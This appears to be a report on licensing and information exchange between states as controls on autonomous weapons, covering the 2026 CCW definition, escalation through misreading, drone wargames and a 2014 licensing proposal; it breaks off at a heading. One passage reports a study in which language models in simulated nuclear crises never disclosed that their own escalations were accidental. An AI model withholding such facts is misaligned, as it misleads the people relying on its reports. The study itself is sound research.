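# Licensing and information exchange between states as controls on autonomous weapons

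## What autonomous weapons, licences and information exchange are

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. People switch it on and set limits on where and against what it may fire, then its sensors and software find the particular target and start the attack. Navies have had such guns since the 1980s to defend against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to react. The war in Ukraine has brought the same ability to small, cheap drones.

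Governments disagree about what to do with such weapons. Some want a treaty that bans at least some of them, while others think existing law is enough. Two controls lie between a ban and no new rules. One is a licence, under which a state or a company may develop, keep, transfer or use an autonomous weapon only with an authority's permission and on its conditions. The other is a regular exchange of information between states about what they hold, what they plan and what has gone wrong. Supporters hope that both would prevent misreading, in which one state is wrong about what another state's weapon can do, what it is doing or what it was sent to do. For example, a border unit may mistake a stray drone for the start of an offensive and shoot back. The drone's owner ordered no attack but now has to respond to a real one. This is called inadvertent escalation, in which a state's actions make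 a conflict more violent although the state neither meant nor expected them to.

### The definition of September 2026

ASIL Insights (2025), a series of legal briefings, noted that international law still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, states agreed on a working definition in the Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts text on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. CCW decisions need consensus, so the wording had to satisfy the United States, Russia and China as well as the states that want a ban.

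Paragraph 25 of the Group's final report describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Identifying means recognising that an object is of the sort the weapon may attack, selecting means choosing a particular object, and engaging means firing at it or flying into it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection as the core of the definition. That seems right, because a heat-seeking missile also steers itself to its target, but a pilot has chosen which aircraft to attack.

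The word "capable" makes the definition depend on what a system can do. Before the Group adopted the paragraph, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how states had understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations had proposed wording based on a system's primary function or the purpose behind its design, but the Group did not adopt it. So a manufacturer cannot take a drone outside the definition by selling it as remote-controlled if its software also has a mode for finding and attacking targets alone. Nigeria's delegate, in the United Nations transcript of the debate on 31 August, defended the approach as clear and technologically neutral. However, this capability is harder for an outsider to check than range or payload, because two drones that look identical may differ only in their code.

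A system can meet the condition about loss of life without being used to kill. The Chair understood the definition to cover any system capable of causing loss of life whenever someone uses it. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated more plainly that a weapon that can kill is still covered even if it can also be used only to injure people or destroy objects.

A weapon can still count as autonomous if a human set its target parameters. Suppose that an officer programs a drone to attack any armoured vehicle inside a five-kilometre square. The officer has chosen the class of target, but the drone picks the individual vehicles, so it is an autonomous weapon. The Chair contrasted this with a "specific group of targets", meaning a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as one particular formation. If the officer has found a column of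 six tanks and sends six missiles at it, it is natural to say that a person selected the targets. The two cases can be hard to distinguish, because the column may scatter among other vehicles while the missiles are in the air, and the software then has to work out which tanks the officer meant.

It is also unclear what counts as one weapon. Earlier drafts of the definition required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), gives the example of a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, which can fire without it. The Chair maintained that the newer phrase, "operating together", means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second machine confirm it and a third fire, and the next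 engagement may use three others. Read literally, the definition could then cover sensors that are not weapons, and nobody could say in advance which combination is the weapon. This would be a more serious problem for a licensing authority than for a lawyer interpreting the definition, because the authority must know what object it is licensing.

Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the definition. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that a draft of the definition would not cover such decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. It is fair to ask whether the person who approves a recommendation does more than press a button, but paragraph 25 does not settle this.

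All this is provisional. The Chair called the paragraph a "working characterization", and Turkey agreed to it on the understanding that it is only descriptive and leaves states free to agree on another definition later.

### Weapons in service

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the American military automated the chain piecemeal, with machines that tracked targets, ranked them, timed the shot or guided a munition in its last seconds. Eventually it fielded weapons that could carry out the whole chain.

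The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, is the standard example. In its automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, identifies which are a threat and fires, while a sailor watches and can stop it. By about 2015 at least thirty countries had defensive systems with a similar supervised mode, to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that leave no time for a human decision. The Phalanx normally fires at objects with nobody aboard, but it can also hit a crewed aircraft and does not need the sailor to fire, so on the Chair's reading it is an autonomous weapon. A licensing scheme that adopted paragraph 25 unchanged would therefore have to license or exempt a large stock of old and fairly well understood weapons from the outset. The 2025 draft expressly left open the option of excluding certain types.

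Small attack drones are the newer case. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between drone and pilot, so engineers have written software that finishes the attack without the link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone tracks the image and steers itself over the last stretch. A human has identified and selected the target, and only the engagement is automatic. A software update may be enough to let the same drone recognise vehicles and choose among them when no pilot has marked anything, and it would then fall under paragraph 25.

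Drones of this more independent kind have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first deaths of this kind. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The same article attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to autonomous weapons, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reports that the AI on a Russian drone picked its own target. Both articles argue for new rules, and the description of the Bakhmut attack relies on a manufacturer with a product to sell. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations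 growing* (2026) refers more cautiously to "growing reports" of deployment. These accounts establish that such attacks happen. They don't show how many there have been or the software's error rate, which a licensing authority would want to see.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous weapons as it does other weapons. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and may direct attacks only at the former (distinction). They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing another moment (precautions). Weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, or that cause unnecessary suffering, are unlawful altogether.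 On the same reasoning, the 2025 draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires in the circumstances. These duties bind states and people, not the weapons themselves.

How much the rules restrict autonomous weapons depends heavily on the setting. An automatic gun firing at missiles raises a serious problem of distinction in a harbour full of ferries but hardly any over open sea. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) therefore concludes that distinction limits where, when and how armies may deploy autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. In the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate went further and saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions.

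Humanitarian law has its own checking procedure, the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, accepted the Group's report on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations, and that the text does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

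### What makes a permission a licence

A licence is advance, conditional permission from an authority, which can refuse, suspend or withdraw it. For example, a navy that wants an automatic gun for its patrol boats applies to a licensing authority, which might be a national regulator or an international body, and submits the design and trial results. The authority compares the results with a standard, such as a maximum rate at which the gun fires on the wrong object. If the gun passes, the authority grants the licence with conditions. The navy may switch on the automatic mode only in certain waters, must keep an officer at the controls who can stop the gun, and must report every malfunction. If the gun does worse in service than in trials, the authority suspends the licence and the navy has to turn the automatic mode off.

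The power to withdraw a licence matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a cannon, because an autonomous weapon can change after approval. New software may alter how it recognises targets, so the weapon deployed at sea may behave differently from the one that passed the trials. The 2025 draft called for states to repeat their review after any modification that significantly affects targeting. A licensing system could require a new application for the same change.

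A licence can cover different acts. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson have proposed one for developing and using autonomous weapons. An authority could also license their transfer or their retention, which means keeping them in stock, whether used or not.

No weapon can be approved under a ban, however good its trial results. Licensing makes sense only if some autonomous weapons should be approved, so someone who thinks a machine should never select a human target will find no licensing standard acceptable. A voluntary code is at the opposite extreme from a ban. A state promises to behave in a certain way, needs no authority's approval before deploying a weapon, and mainly risks its reputation if it breaks that promise.

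A legal review differs from a licence, although both involve examining a weapon before it enters service. In a review, the state that wants the weapon also judges it, and need not show its reasoning to anyone. The review covers only lawfulness in war, and a weapon that satisfies humanitarian law can still start a crisis. For example, an automatic gun might accurately hit a foreign warship that would be a lawful target in wartime, but doing so in peacetime could start a war. A licensing authority could make the risk of such an incident part of its standard, but licensing does not in itself guarantee that it would.

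### Confidence-building measures and the claim for both controls

Information exchange is a type of what diplomats call confidence-building measures: arrangements, often voluntary, by which states reduce mistrust through information, contact or restraint. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European states agreed to notify one another of large military exercises. States could still hold the exercises, but neighbours who had been notified had less reason to mistake tanks near the border for an invasion force.

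States could exchange information about autonomous weapons in two forms. A declaration is a regular statement, perhaps yearly, of what a state holds, permits or plans. A notification is a message about one event, such as a deployment next week or a drone that stopped obeying its controllers ten minutes ago. Neither is much use if the recipient thinks it is false, so proposals often add verification, in which others check whether a declaration is true or a rule is being followed.

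This report tests the claim that licences and information exchange would work together. Licences would keep unreliable weapons out of service, so fewer weapons would do things nobody ordered. Information exchange would help rivals tell routine activity and malfunctions from attacks, so the remaining incidents would provoke fewer mistaken responses. Licences would have this effect only if trials predict how a weapon behaves in the field, amid jamming and opposing weapons that the trials did not reproduce, and if unreliable weapons, rather than reliable ones under reckless orders, cause many of the incidents. Information exchange would work only if a message arrives before the other side acts and the recipient believes it. The two controls are also in some tension, because the better a state's licensed weapons are known to perform, the less plausible it sounds when that state explains an attack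 as a malfunction.

Neither licensing nor information exchange is yet an international obligation for autonomous weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition.

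## How autonomous weapons can lead states to misread one another

A state learns about its rivals' weapons largely by watching them. It can see what a vehicle looks like, where it is and what it does, but it has to infer what else the vehicle could do, what its owner wants it for and whether anyone ordered its latest move. These inferences are often wrong for ordinary weapons too, but with those the observer can at least assume that a person chose the target.

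States can misread one another even when a weapon works as intended. Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides unintended escalation into two kinds. Accidental escalation starts with a mistake, such as a weapon hitting the wrong target. Inadvertent escalation, a term that in its broader sense covers both kinds, is used here for escalation that starts with a deliberate act that a state considers harmless but its adversary considers a serious provocation. Trials before a licence is granted might identify a weapon that hits the wrong target, but they would not identify one that works perfectly and alarms neighbouring states.

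### Capability that an observer cannot see

An analyst with a good photograph of a foreign drone still cannot tell whether the drone can choose its own targets. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observe that the difference may be a single checkbox on the operator's screen. They doubt that any state would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software. Even if a state did, it could change the setting back within minutes of the inspection.

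Analysts have to rely on what governments and manufacturers choose to say about autonomous weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target, in 16 countries. It criticizes governments and manufacturers for often being vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it in combat without human oversight. Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate, because an army gains little by telling its enemy which drones will keep attacking when their radio link fails.

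Observers can underestimate or overestimate a drone's autonomy. Suppose a patrol ship's captain jams the radio link of a drone that is following the ship, believing the drone is harmless once it is cut off from its pilot. If the drone's software starts choosing targets when it loses the link, the captain has put the ship in danger. A captain who mistakes a camera drone for an autonomous weapon may shoot it down needlessly.

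Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre list hidden capability among many risks in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They argue that as military power moves into software, governments will find it harder to compare their forces with a rival's, and a government that gets the comparison wrong may start or provoke a war it would otherwise have avoided. They concede that the same technology could also make rivals' forces more visible by helping intelligence agencies sift what they collect. But better analysis of satellite pictures would mainly help an agency count drones and would not reveal what their software can do.

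A government threatened with an automatic nuclear launch would rarely have confirmation that the system was switched on, so it would have to guess whether the threat was automatic or a bluff. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an experiment on British public opinion, removed this uncertainty from its scenario. Respondents read about a crisis over Russian forces in Estonia in which Vladimir Putin makes a nuclear threat. In one version, Putin would take the final decision. In the other, a computer would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that the system is switched on.

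### Defences that look like preparations for attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article. A state that arms itself only for protection still makes its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought that the problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when observers can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When both are true, even a state that only wants to be left alone has reason to arm quickly and, in a crisis, to strike first.

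Other states are unlikely to misread an automatic gun on a warship, because it has a short range and plainly protects the ship. Mobile weapons are harder to interpret. If a state stores several thousand autonomous attack drones near its border to stop an invasion by tanks, its neighbour sees containers full of drones within reach of its own airfields. An army that is about to invade with tanks has to bring up fuel, bridging equipment and field hospitals, and analysts look for these. A drone attack needs far less preparation, so the neighbour can infer almost nothing from the absence of such signs. It may conclude that an attack is coming when the drones' owner has only prepared to resist one.

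Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems are already hard to classify as defensive or offensive, since they return fire at the source of an incoming shot. They also expect swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, to favour the attacker, because a swarm can come from many directions at once, costs relatively little and puts none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. They accept that none of these features is radically new by itself, but think that together they give a state a strong incentive to attack first. If they are right, both of Jervis's conditions for a severe security dilemma would hold. But the war in Ukraine gives some reason for doubt, because drones there have made it extremely dangerous for either army to cross open ground, which helps whichever side is defending.

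Autonomous weapons could also lead a state to mistake a conventional attack for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO wants to drive out an invading army, but Russia may use the same radars and command networks to protect and direct its nuclear forces, so officials in Moscow see the first stage of an attempt to disarm them. They might then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons before they lose them. Crewed bombers and cruise missiles could create the same impression, and Laird says Russia already views American precision weapons this way, so autonomous weapons would add to an existing fear.

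### Orders, malfunctions and what lies between

If a foreign drone fires on a border post and kills two soldiers, their government will naturally infer that somebody ordered the attack. Horowitz and Scharre ask how that government could know whether the attack was a signal from the other country's leaders or an accident. They point out that this is an old problem, because officers sometimes exceed their orders. Autonomous weapons add more ways for the inference to be wrong.

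An autonomous weapon's software may do exactly what its programmers wrote, in a situation they did not foresee, and produce an act that no commander would have wanted. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an instruction to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A lieutenant who unexpectedly meets a fishing boat can judge how to apply this, but a programmer has to turn it into rules long beforehand, and the weapon will follow those rules even if they no longer make sense. If it then fires on the boat, its government would mislead people equally by calling this a malfunction or by saying that it had ordered the shot.

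The owner may also be unable to stop a weapon. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they work without a radio link, but nobody can recall a weapon without one. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which armies fought after the signing of the treaty to end the War of 1812 because the news had not reached them. A drone attack an hour after a ceasefire looks like a broken promise, although the drone's owner may have spent that hour trying to contact it.

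Governments that disagree about regulation acknowledge these dangers. In a March 2023 paper reproduced by Puscas, Russia listed loss of control through technical failure or hacking among the risks of weapons with AI. Pakistan warned in a paper the same month that autonomous weapons could set off a spiral of reprisals. Hacking makes an attack even harder to interpret, because if a third party has taken over the weapon, the owner did not order the attack and the weapon may be working properly.

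Such mistakes have happened with the American Patriot air-defence system. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air and its computer classifies them. The battery can fire automatically or only when its crew orders it to. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the computer had classified the descending aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to the headquarters that could have corrected them, so they accepted the classification and fired. About a day later, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile and destroyed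 the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile.

People made the final decision in the Tornado's case, so it is an example of misplaced trust in a computer more than of a weapon acting alone. Researchers are still studying that trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who had to identify a military target with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. Such experiments can show how readily people defer to a machine's advice, but they do not address how a foreign government interprets the resulting shot.

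*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, recommends studying past attacks on friendly and civilian targets for lessons about more advanced systems. The Patriot cases show that such weapons can fail badly in the field. But Britain never mistook the loss of the Tornado for a deliberate American attack, because the two countries were allies fighting the same war and British investigators could examine what had happened. If the battery had shot down an Iranian aircraft that had strayed over the border, Iran would have seen similar wreckage but would have had little reason to believe an American explanation. The F-16 incident is more worrying because the pilot misread a friendly radar and fired on it, even though both were part of the same air campaign under one command.

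*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between language models in which an accident sometimes made a player's action more violent than it had intended. The game told only that player about the accident and prompted it to consider signalling this to its opponent, but no model explicitly said that the act was unintended. The models also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. In humans, psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and intentions while overlooking their circumstances. Language models may reproduce this tendency because they learn from human writing, so the result does not show how often real governments make the same error. It is still a reason for states to agree before a crisis, when none of them yet has an accident to hide, to notify each other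 of malfunctions.

### Machines that react to each other

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable, meaning that each side would have stronger reasons to attack early and less time to find out whether it needs to. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban.

The argument starts from speed. A drone that waits for a pilot's permission tends to lose to one that does not, so militaries that expect fast opponents will take the pilot out of the decision. Two rivals in a severe political crisis might then have swarms flying close to each other. The swarm that fires first may destroy the other almost at once, so the software on each side has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack by dodging or shooting back. Some of those signs will be false. Sunlight glinting on metal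 may resemble a rocket flame, or a drone may swerve because of a fault. If one swarm shoots in response to a false sign, the other responds to a real attack, and the two sides are fighting without either government having decided to.

Nobody could rule this out by testing, because a state cannot test its own swarm against a rival's secret software. A licensing authority would have the same problem. It could test a swarm alone or against an imitation of the enemy's, but the danger comes from how the two real swarms interact.

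Altmann and Sauer cite two commercial mishaps as evidence that programs can interact in this way. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, computerised trading contributed to a sudden collapse of American share prices before automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. A stock exchange can impose circuit breakers on everyone who trades there, but no authority can impose them on two armies. Altmann and Sauer add that people performed this function during the Cold War. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, from causes such as sunlight reflected off clouds or a training tape loaded by accident. Officers had ten to thirty minutes to check a warning of missiles and several hours to check one of bombers, which was enough to discover the error.

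After a fight between swarms, each government would probably have some wreckage and the records from its own drones. Those records would show the enemy making the first threatening move, because that is what the drones had reacted to. Officials on both sides could therefore honestly but wrongly conclude that the enemy had attacked.

All this could happen only if militaries permit their software to fire on such weak evidence. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that militaries have a good reason not to, since a weapon that fires so readily also endangers its owner's forces. Competition may weaken this caution. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, but that it might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism would operate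 only if both sides had such weapons.

A fight between swarms would also have to spread before it became a war. Horowitz and Scharre expect that people would usually still decide how to respond to an incident, and losing two hundred drones does not force anyone to launch missiles. Puscas notes that accidental wars have been relatively rare, because leaders in very tense situations have more often than not looked for a way out. That record supports optimism about a single clash that ends in a minute and leaves both capitals untouched. But it is much weaker evidence about a conflict in which the next attack may arrive before anyone has understood the last one, because the leaders in those earlier crises had time to look for a way out.

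Laird worries that a government that fears a sudden, crippling attack by autonomous weapons may strike first. Once fighting has begun, the weapons may also respond badly to signals that a human opponent would understand. For example, a commander may reduce the rate of attacks to give diplomats a chance. Software built to exploit every tactical opening would advance during the lull, and the commander would think the enemy had answered restraint with a new offensive.

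### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Governments have long put people at risk to show that they are serious. When a state sends a frigate with two hundred sailors, a rival knows that an attack would kill some of them and that the state would then find it hard to back down. A state that sends a drone to patrol the same waters risks only money. The rival may infer that the state cares less about the waters and that shooting down the drone would be safe. The rival would be wrong if the state cares as much as ever and sent a drone simply because one was available.

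Iran's destruction of an American drone on 20 June 2019 is the best-known case. The drone was an unarmed Global Hawk, a large navy surveillance aircraft that cost about $130 million. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. Relations were already very poor because President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. *Ladder theory part I* (The World, 2022) points out that the incident had many of the ingredients of a wider war. Trump later said he called off strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due, because the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference.

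A leader who did not want a war would have had reason to give that explanation even if it was not the main one. Still, it fits what happened, and it also fits two earlier incidents that *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

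On the day of the Iranian attack, Trump suggested that it was probably a mistake by someone "loose and stupid", whereas the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called it a clear message to the United States. If Trump meant what he said, he mistook a deliberate act for an error, and his mistake helped to keep the peace. If he did not, the possibility of an error still gave him a way to avoid a war. Uncertainty about who ordered an attack can therefore reduce the risk of war by giving a government that wants to hold back an excuse to do so.

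Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used wargames to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had thirty minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between Dakastan, a fictional American ally, and its fictional neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three received the same scenario, except that the aircraft was an MC-12, which has similar capabilities, and its crew of four had died.

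All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily and accepted greater risks, and two of their teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. They still showed some caution, and one team chose to bomb hangars because few people were likely to be inside.

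Seven games is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim that it permits statistical inference. But if the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed games only once in 35 times. The result is therefore probably not luck. Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey and asked them to choose among five responses, from doing nothing to bombing the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived and been rescued or captured. The deaths in the wargame therefore do not explain the whole difference.

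This is good evidence that losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing a crew, and it counts against the more dramatic predictions about drones and war. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can now confront each other while stopping well short of attacking people.

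But if states retaliate little for an attack on a drone, rivals have less reason not to shoot at one, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. In a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he described a moral hazard in which leaders who can act without risking their own people may start more confrontations, although most will be less intense. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the same from autonomous weapons and fear that some of these small conflicts will grow. The total risk depends on whether the number of confrontations rises faster than the danger of each one falls, and no experiment described here measures that.

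The finding also has limited bearing on autonomous weapons. In Lin-Greenberg's games and in the Iranian case, the target was an unarmed, remotely piloted drone, and its owner had to decide how to respond to losing equipment. The danger described earlier is that an autonomous weapon will kill people on the other side. Even if the attacker had no crew of its own at risk, a government whose soldiers have died is in the position of the three teams that lost a crew, all of which recommended strikes.

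### A simulated crisis in East Asia

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* reports a wargame in which the attacking side also had autonomous weapons. Its players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future where all of them had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

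In the game, China began by announcing that it would impose its will on the region. To show their resolve, the United States and Japan held a large naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies decided that this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The game ended with the fleets in retreat. The American players said they would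 have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

States misread one another in several ways in this game. The autonomous setting was meant to send a message, but an observer cannot see a setting, and the owner risks almost nothing by announcing one. The Americans could not work out what China wanted from its one-ship blockade, because a machine had suggested it and they could not reconstruct why. China may also have thought that attacking only uncrewed ships and aircraft kept the risk low. The allies tolerated the first loss, but after several they responded by killing people, which fits Lin-Greenberg's earlier suggestion that restraint might not survive repeated attacks on drones.

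RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can pause to think and losing machines matters less than losing people. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. In the wargame, the allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the allies' caution let China keep the initiative and choose when to escalate. This is a serious obstacle to any rule that asks states to keep people in charge of decisions, because a state that follows the rule alone may be safer from accidents but worse off in a confrontation.

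RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account supports this less than it supports RAND's other findings. The players had time to deliberate about the decisive steps, such as sinking the crewed submarine, and the problem was mostly that they misunderstood one another. Based on that account, the game is better evidence about puzzling machine advice and the low stakes of attacking machines than about fights too fast for people to stop.

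### How far to trust the games

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and compressed time may make wargame players readier to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. If all his players were somewhat too aggressive, the three strikes recommended after the loss of a crew may exaggerate how often real officers would recommend one. But that bias would not explain why the drone teams recommended none, because the groups were randomly assigned and had equally little to lose.

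RAND's game lacks this protection because no second group played through the same crisis with only crewed forces. Such a group might also have ended in a missile exchange. RAND calls the study exploratory, and its lead author, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that games are good for raising questions and producing unexpected insights. The confused reaction to the one-ship blockade, for example, shows how a machine's advice could baffle an opponent, but not how often it would.

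The players were also a narrow group. Lin-Greenberg's were Americans with military backgrounds, who advised a commander and did not have to face voters or a parliament. Political leaders might hold back more, as Trump did in 2019, or might feel they had to be seen to act. Officers from a country with only a dozen drones might be angrier about losing one. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with civilians and with players from other countries.

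*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that researchers have done little to test the theoretical claim that AI makes crises less stable, beyond reviewing each other's writings. The wargames improve on this, but they leave out the situation in which information exchange would matter most. Lin-Greenberg's players knew that Katunian forces had fired the missile. To test the value of a notification, a researcher would have to confront players with a deadly attack by an autonomous weapon, leave it unclear whether anyone had ordered it, and give only half the teams a message from the other side calling the attack a malfunction.

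## A licence to develop and use, and the test a weapon must pass

A licence is meant to prevent such attacks. Vincent Müller and Thomas Simpson set out a licensing scheme in *Killer Robots* (2014), a four-page memo from the Blavatnik School of Government. They wrote it for the states due to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW that November, and hoped that governments would have the basic structures in place by 2020.

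### The proposal of 2014

An international agency would write technical standards and revise them as the technology changed. The standards would specify how reliably a weapon must tell soldiers from civilians, which is partly a moral and political question, but engineers need a specification to work from. National bodies would adopt the standards, issue licences and control manufacturers. Müller and Simpson expected the extra burden to be modest, because governments would need similar regulators anyway for driverless cars and delivery drones.

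They also wanted to extend the law of war crimes to anyone who distributes or uses a weapon that falls below the standard, and to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon maliciously or with culpable negligence. National courts would try these cases, and the International Criminal Court would step in where a state was unable or unwilling to. A company director could therefore commit a war crime by distributing a substandard weapon, without taking part in a war. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expected the United States, China and Russia to acquire the weapons first. None of them has joined the Court, although it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

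The last two recommendations restrict distribution and use. Companies could distribute only weapons that respect distinction and proportionality better than humans do. An army could use such a weapon to kill only if it had a compelling military reason to automate. Müller and Simpson accept three such reasons: the fighting is too fast for a person, there are too many weapons for operators to control (as in a swarm), or the communication link is unreliable. In all other cases the army should use a remotely piloted weapon, which protects its soldiers equally well and leaves the decision to kill with a human.

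These two rules are in some tension. If trials have shown that a weapon endangers civilians less than humans do, an army should want to use it even when it does not have to. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws roughly this conclusion, partly because such weapons would spare young soldiers the psychological and moral burden of killing. Requiring a compelling reason makes sense only if the trials might be wrong, and Müller and Simpson do justify the requirement by the remaining uncertainty.

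The demand now restricts very little, however, because armies can meet it with their usual reasons for wanting autonomy. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that either army could cite an unreliable communications link along most of the front. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists vulnerable links and the speed of combat among the main pressures on militaries to develop autonomous weapons.

### Medicines, bridges and blame

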